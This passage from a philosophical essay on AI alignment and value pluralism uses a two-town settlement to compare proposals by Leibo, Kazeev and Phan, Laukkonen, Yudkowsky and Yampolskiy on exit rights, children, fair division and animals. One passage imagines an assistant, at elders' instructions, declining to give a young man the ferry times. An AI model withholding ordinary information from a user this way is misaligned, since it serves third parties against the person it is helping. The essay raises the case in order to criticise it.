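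Their justification is that, in practice, courts and customs can keep the peace without shared values. Someone may obey an unwelcome ruling because she accepts the procedure, because the state would force her, because she benefits from the system overall, or out of habit. But if A's members put up with a poor share of the water because they always have, the settlement may be stable and still treat Miriam unfairly. In their earlier paper, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate.

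They would also have reason to distrust the superintelligence that Yampolskiy's proposal requires. He quotes a passage in which a single power rules the physical world so that people can be free in virtual ones. Leibo and colleagues think the fundamental danger is that one entity, or a close coalition, could gain overwhelming power.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would settle some of the rules' content in advance. They argue that an AI should competently solve the user's actual problem while being accurate, honest and lawful. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, so an AI shouldn't help anyone forge evidence or pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. No community could opt out of these requirements. Within them, an AI could adapt to local conventions and to legitimate differences in values, such as individualism against collectivism. A difference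 is legitimate if no external benchmark shows that one side is right, and if an AI can serve either side without violating the requirements. The choice between A and B seems to qualify.

Kazeev and Phan justify the floor by arguing that almost any goal requires accurate information, honesty, competence and predictable rules. The floor therefore covers means rather than ends, like Rawls's "primary goods", which people want whatever their other goals are. They say that public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice, and that developers should publish versions of it for outsiders to challenge.

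This justification has exceptions. If A teaches that God made the world in six days, its members may want a tutor that agrees, which an accurate AI could not do. Kazeev and Phan would answer that accuracy depends on reality, not on what a population prefers. This is a good defence of what the tutor says, but it doesn't show that an accurate tutor would help A survive as a community. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition. The floor would also rule out keeping Miriam in a simulation she takes for the real world, since they forbid even deception that benefits the user.

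In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human and ecological flourishing as well as avoid harm. They picture an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape in which training should lead the AI towards one or more good regions. Some of these suit particular contexts, and one represents flourishing that people direct for themselves, so nobody has to find a single way of life that suits everyone. Users and communities would decide what to aim for, with oversight from many institutions, because they think people should direct their own lives. Miriam could authorise an assistant to remind her to pray on evenings when she would rather not, but nobody else could authorise this for her.

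*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them. In the settlement, this could make agreement easier, because both banks could accept one standard for an AI that manages the water supply while each set its own for an AI that teaches. The agreement itself would justify the standards. Kazeev and Phan object that people whose values fall below the floor could use the negotiation to get those values approved. This is most likely when the people who would be harmed are absent. If the theatre-goers had a veto, they would reject any standard that helped the zealot drive them out.

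### Caring how the neighbours live

The value of 8 that Miriam gave the divided site assumes that she cares only about her own side of the river. Suppose that she also grieves over how Daniel lives, and that this lowers the site's value to her to 4. She now prefers the mixed town (C), which is still worth 5 to her because Daniel would at least hear the prayers there. Daniel still prefers the divided site, so the two disagree and the Pareto rule no longer favours it over C.

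The AI could restore the agreement by ignoring what people want for others. Daniel would see this as ordinary respect for privacy. But Miriam's tradition may hold that neighbours are responsible for one another's souls, in which case the AI would exclude one of her central values before they had started to negotiate.

Yudkowsky had a similar argument with a reader who worried that CEV could coerce people. The reader, a self-described libertarian, denied that he was imposing his views on anyone, since he wanted people to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that building that principle into the AI would still make the choice for all of humanity. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without consent, but had become unsure because so much of human life consists of such effects. He also accepted that if the libertarians were right, his collective procedure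 was wrong.

Miriam wants Daniel to flourish, but in a way that he would experience as a loss, so Yampolskiy's exception for agents who want others to be worse served doesn't quite describe her. A personal universe could give her a devout simulated Daniel and make her forget that he was simulated. But her wish is about the real Daniel, so the simulated one would leave it unfulfilled however happy he made her. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's example of the boxes, Fred wanted the diamond, and an empty box that he believed held it would not have satisfied his wish.

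Leibo and colleagues expect communities to make claims on outsiders and don't treat this as a failure. A religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, environmental groups seek laws that bind industries with other priorities, and indigenous communities try to make developers negotiate under traditional land rules. A healthy society often has to manage such claims instead of rejecting them. In the settlement, Miriam might win a quiet holy day on the bridge while Daniel keeps his theatre open. This is probably the most either could expect, but it is a compromise, so they still have to negotiate despite their separate ways of life.

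### Lives that need a whole society

Some people want a life that they can't have by themselves. Miriam can live as A's members do only if she has neighbours who keep the same calendar, teachers for the children and a court that people obey. Suppose this takes at least 100 households and A has 110. If eleven households move across the river, the other 99 lose the life they wanted, although each of the eleven only exercised a right to move. If the rules forbid leaving, the 99 can keep that life, but the eleven are trapped in A.

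The right to leave can change A even if nobody uses it. Members of an enclosed community may value being bound to one another whatever happens. Once the AI guarantees everyone a house in B, staying becomes a decision that each member keeps making. Some would find their devotion more meaningful because they chose it. Others would feel they had lost something, as a couple who wanted to marry for life might if the only marriage available could be ended at a month's notice.

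Yampolskiy's divorce option has this effect on any shared universe. His alternative is to fill a private universe with simulated believers who never leave. But if these believers have no experiences, Miriam is praying alone, and if they do, they need a right to leave as much as she does.

Giving communities control over their AI systems doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose A's elders instruct its assistants to discourage members from leaving, and a young man asks one for the ferry times. Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to keep the power to decide, but here their decisions conflict. The floor at least prevents the assistant from telling him there is no ferry. The assistant could still decline to answer, since Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a way to satisfy every constraint while being less useful. He would then be free to leave only if he could find the timetable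 elsewhere.

A minimum right to leave seems justified despite what A would lose, because a community that must hide the ferry times from its members has weak evidence that they want to stay. This argument assumes that what individual members want matters more than keeping the community whole, an assumption Daniel will accept more readily than A's elders will.

### Children

Adults can choose a way of life, but children have to grow up in one before they can choose. Yudkowsky raised this problem as an objection to any AI that simply gives each individual what she wants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, an idea that exists only in her genes and her parents' minds. An AI that extrapolated her wishes alone might turn her into what he called a super-infant. A personal universe that adapted to a baby's preferences could have the same result, because she has no settled values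 to guide it.

Yudkowsky suggested that humanity might require immature minds to develop sufficiently before deciding where to go next, as a six-year-old would have to grow to eighteen. This sets the age at which a child can choose, but not where she should grow up. A child raised in A will probably want to stay there, while one raised in B will probably find A suffocating. Raising every child in the mixed town wouldn't be neutral, because it would give them all a third upbringing and leave A with no children growing up there.

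The shared rules could instead require each town to prepare its children for life in the other. A would have to teach the skills needed to earn a living in the city, which might take up hours it now spends on religious texts. B would have to teach A's language and prayers well enough for its children to join A as adults. Without that teaching, someone raised in B may have no more of a real choice than someone raised in A who never learned a trade. People who defend a child's right to leave often think only of what A must teach.

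In arguing against copying local values, Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The gap suggests that many parents use physical punishment without believing it necessary, so some of the practice might disappear if parents lived by their own considered views. The floor offers only limited protection against the rest. Physical punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness doesn't exclude it there. An AI must accurately report that it harms children, but a parent could accept this and care more about obedience. Kazeev and Phan allow for separate safety limits on requests that are lawful but harmful, and children's protection would depend mostly on those limits.

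They also say that competence depends on the user's goal, and that choosing a goal is a legitimate value tradeoff when people disagree about it. A recommendation about schooling, for example, might aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. But here the user is a parent, and the person who lives with the result is a child. Authorisation by the user fails in the same way, because the parent gives it and an infant can't authorise anything. Whoever writes the shared rules has to decide how far parents may choose for the child. Her later gratitude would prove little, because either upbringing could produce it.

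### Dividing the site

A critic may say that the AI has been ranking outcomes all along. By deciding how much land each town gets and what people can take with them when they leave, it favours some arrangements over others. Miriam would still rather have the whole site for A, which is worth 10 to her, and Daniel would rather have it all for B. The Pareto rule doesn't rank dividing the site above either of these outcomes, so the AI also has to assume that neither Miriam nor Daniel is entitled to the whole site.

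But people can sometimes agree on a division without agreeing on much else. Leibo and colleagues mention a familiar way to share a cake, in which one person cuts and the other picks first. Miriam could draw a line across the site so that she would be equally happy to build A on either part, and Daniel could then choose the part he prefers for B. Neither would prefer the other's part. Each would only have to compare two pieces of land for a purpose they understand, without comparing A with B or Miriam's disappointment with Daniel's.

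This is a good reply to the critic as long as two parties have equal claims and care only about their own parts. But suppose the site has 100 hectares, and eighty settlers are like Daniel and twenty like Miriam. Equal shares for the towns give each 50 hectares, or 2.5 per settler in A and 0.625 per settler in B. Equal shares for the settlers give A 20 hectares and B 80. If A has to grow its own food and needs at least 30 hectares, it can exist only under the first rule. Leibo and colleagues note that people might also give more cake to whoever deserves more, or less to someone on a diet, so even what counts as a fair division depends on context.

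Rules about leaving raise similar questions. Suppose A's members own everything in common. If each person who leaves can take a full share, A may have to sell its fields after a bad year. If they must leave with nothing, only those with friends in B can afford to go.

The AI may still need fewer comparisons than it would to find the best life. Suppose that B needs at least 40 hectares. Both towns can then exist if A gets between 30 and 60, and the AI can reject a split of 5 and 95 without knowing exactly how to weigh one settler's claim against another's. To settle on a figure within that range, it would have to defend one by some principle of fairness or let the settlers bargain, and the result of bargaining would depend on the disagreement point. Abundance would also help, because small errors in the shares would do little harm if every person could have more computing power than she could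 use. But some people may want their way of life to spread without limit, and two such people would still compete for resources even if they had a whole supercluster to share.

### Who counts before the division

The cake method also assumes that only Miriam and Daniel are entitled to cake. Suppose both towns want meat and agree to put the animal farms on an island in the river, where nobody has to smell them. This plan satisfies the Pareto rule if the townspeople are the only stakeholders, because they all prefer it, but not if the animals are stakeholders too, because then the agreement isn't unanimous.

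Some critics of CEV argue on these grounds that an AI should extrapolate the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer. They compare leaving these beings out to extrapolating only the interests of men, or of the head of the laboratory that built the AI. After enough reflection, men might want everyone else to be treated fairly, but few people would rely on that if they could include everyone from the start. The critics think the risk is greater for animals, because people feel less sympathy for them and already make enormous numbers of them suffer on farms. They accept that practical reasons could outweigh this argument when developers decide what to do.

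Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. This avoids giving the programmers' views about animals special weight, but someone still has to choose who takes part in the first vote. If only humans do, chimpanzees can be admitted only if the extrapolated humans agree.

Including animals would make the division much harder. A hen can't draw a line across the site, so someone would have to decide what her interests are and represent them. If each animal counted as much as each settler, the hens could outvote both towns. If they counted for less, the AI would need a way to compare a hen's suffering with Miriam's loss.

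Personal universes raise the same question about their simulated inhabitants. Yudkowsky worried that a selfish majority might let people do anything they liked with their own computing power, including creating and torturing innocent beings. That majority would lose nothing under the rule, though it would go against the voters who care about fairness. In one of Yampolskiy's universes, a user may play the villain, and whether this harms anyone depends on whether the other characters can feel anything.
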